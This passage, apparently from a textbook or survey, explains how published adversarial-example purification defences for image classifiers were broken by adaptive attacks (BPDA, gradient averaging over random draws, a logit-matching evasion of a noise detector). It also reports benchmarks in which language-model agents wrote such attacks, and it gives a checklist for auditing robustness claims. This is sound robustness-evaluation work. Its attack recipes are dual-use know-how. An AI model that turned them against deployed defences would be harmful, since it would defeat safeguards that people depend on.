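By 2020, most designers tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one built for their particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one using existing techniques, even though nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Three of the thirteen defences alter the input before classifying it.

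ME-Net drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity and restarted the attack several times, but they computed each gradient from a single random draw. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, that attack left 35% accuracy. Averaging each gradient over 40 draws lowered accuracy to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training but no purifier keeps over 40%.

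Tramèr and colleagues also attacked ME-Net's classifier without the purifier and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining 15% accuracy may therefore come from training on reconstructed images rather than from purifying the input. They then tried using BPDA only for the reconstruction and the real gradient for the dropped pixels, which is normally the better choice but was slightly worse here.

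Mixup Inference blends each input with other images in a 60:40 ratio and averages the logits over 15 blends. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy under a blind attack and about 57% under their adaptive attack, which averaged several finished adversarial examples, each made with a weak attack. When Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the classifier's 42.5% without it.

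The third purifier keeps only the strongest frequencies in an image and was meant to resist L0 attacks, which change few pixels. Its designers tested it only with blind attacks and reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels. That result gave reason for doubt, because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. Every step was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran the L0 version of CW through the purifier. The median adversarial example changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

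A defence can also fail without any clear warning sign in its paper. One detector in the study adds noise to an input and rejects it if the logits change too much. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. It detects CW's examples because they are so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their logits substantially, and PGD's because their confidence is unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image xₜ from another class and minimised ‖Z(x') − Z(xₜ)‖₂², averaged over the noise, to give the adversarial example logits like those of a clean image. The detector caught none of the resulting examples. Passing all five checks is therefore only a minimum, and an evaluation also has to consider what the particular defence measures.

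### Purifiers that optimise at test time

Many purifiers run a small optimisation on every input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested nine such defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). Seven of the nine change the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. The second column describes what the optimisation or denoising does, and "time" is how long it takes to classify an image relative to the classifier alone.

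| Purifier | What it does to the input | Time | Classifier alone | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 0.0 | 69.71 | 33.7 |
| SOAP | Makes the outputs for two altered copies agree | 518× | 0.0 | 51.02 | 3.7 |
| ATLD+ | Makes a second network rate it as clean | 4× | 7.7 | 65.07 | 12.6 |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's suspicion | 40× | 49.3 | 52.65 | 43.8 |
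| Contrastive purifier | Restores the usual similarity between altered copies | 407× | 59.4 | 63.83 | 58.4 |
| Hedge defence | Raises the classifier's loss summed over all classes | 46× | 63.0 | 65.70 | 61.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 8× | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

The last four purifiers had an adversarially trained classifier behind them, and none of them improved on it. The clearest gain from a better attack was against ADP. Its original evaluation used BPDA, even though the purifier was fully differentiable. Croce and colleagues used the real gradient, averaged over 200 draws, and halved the reported accuracy with ten steps of APGD.

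In SOAP's original tests, the fast gradient sign method often beat PGD, which was a warning sign. The identity version of BPDA uses only the gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the final image and all the intermediate ones, which pushed the whole purification towards a mistake.

The anti-adversary purifier alters an input to make the classifier more confident in the answer it has already given. This should not change the answer, so the purifier can only make the attacker's gradients worse. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. Accuracy under RayS was 66.6% with and without the purifier. Adversarial examples transferred from the classifier lowered both figures to 63.7%.

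The contrastive purifier's 63.83% accuracy is against CW, but its designers ran CW on the classifier alone. They also transferred AutoAttack's examples, which gave a higher accuracy of 67.79%. AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, but by default it returns the original image when it fails. Because the classifier was robust, most of the transferred images were clean. A tester should instead transfer the image with the highest loss, even if it did not fool the classifier.

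When Croce and colleagues also fixed the random numbers, the contrastive purifier's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed about two points. These figures may slightly understate the purifier's accuracy, because it compares images within a batch and Croce and colleagues had to use batches of 50 instead of 512. The AID-purifier did help on one other dataset, street-view house numbers, where it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 10.5% to 25.0%, but ordinary adversarial training gives over 40% there.

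### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace that expert work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could write the attacks. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within a standard L∞ limit, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

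The agent worked in four steps, which would also suit a human tester:

1. Get the defended model to run on an image and return class probabilities.
2. Make that computation differentiable.
3. Check that a single gradient step does some damage.
4. Extend it to an iterative attack.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defences, respectively. In one failure, it replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is differentiable but useless. When the gradient pointed in unhelpful directions, the agent never found the remedy. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

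In the conference version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so current agents would probably break more than 37%. In related work on attacks against language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a defence.

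The 2020 argument now looks too strong, though it is still right that an agent's failure is no better evidence of a working defence than any other failed attack. The benchmark's threshold also favours defences, since a purifier that falls from 90% to 46% counts as unbroken.

### Auditing a claim of 90%

Suppose a random purifier has a reported clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 90% against CW. We can tell whether the 90% reflects a working defence or a failed attack by asking five questions.

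When a purification defence loses only two points of accuracy under CW and keeps 90%, the meaning of that result depends on whether the attack computed its loss on the adversarial image x' or on the purified image P(x'). If it used x', the attack ignored the purifier. The result then only supports a claim about ready-made attacks, and CW needs to be rerun on P(x'). If it used P(x') but approximated the purifier's gradient with BPDA, the 90% is an upper bound on robust accuracy that may be very loose, particularly for a denoiser. Exact gradients would make the figure more believable.

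A reported accuracy of 90% depends on the κ and c used in the attack. In a blind test, κ = 0 is the easy case for the defence, so the evaluators should report the lowest accuracy over a range of κ. In an end-to-end test, κ = 0 is acceptable if they averaged the margin loss over the purifier's random draws. A single fixed c is a bigger problem. If c is too large, the attack may stop at a distortion of 0.8 on an image that has an adversarial example at 0.4, and at a limit of 0.5 that image would wrongly count as robust. Searching for c would lower the 90% accuracy or leave it unchanged.

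A defence can appear to work because its designers ran the attack with too few iterations or draws. Tramèr and colleagues consider even 1,000 iterations rather few for CW, because of its search over c. For PGD on random purifiers, Dou and colleagues used 200 iterations with 20 draws each. If the designers used 100 iterations and one draw, a tester can take 100 of their images, double each setting in turn and count the new failures. If 8 of the 90 surviving images now fail, accuracy on the sample is 82%, and the tester should keep doubling until the accuracy settles. The final check should use fresh draws, as Du and colleagues did in their tests.

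If the 90% robust accuracy was measured with no limit on distortion, the attack failed, because a successful adversarial image always exists when distortion is unlimited. The figure is then not evidence about the purifier. If CW succeeded on every image without a limit, but the distortions it found exceeded a stated L2 limit on 90% of them, the figure is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at that limit. An L∞ limit would be a poor choice because CW does not minimise the largest pixel change.

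What a 90% accuracy under attack means depends on how many times each altered image was submitted. With one submission, 90% estimates the average accuracy over the defence's random draws. If the attacker may try ten times, the figure will be lower, and the clean accuracy should be recalculated by the same rule. The 90% could be too low if the attack code stored an image after a single lucky misclassification and never submitted it again, because some of the attack's successes would not be real.

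Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend making claims specific enough for others to test. Here, the designers could write that accuracy is at most 90% at an L2 limit of 0.5, averaged over 50 new submissions of each image, under CW with exact gradients through the purifier and 20 draws per gradient. Another tester could then try to lower that figure.
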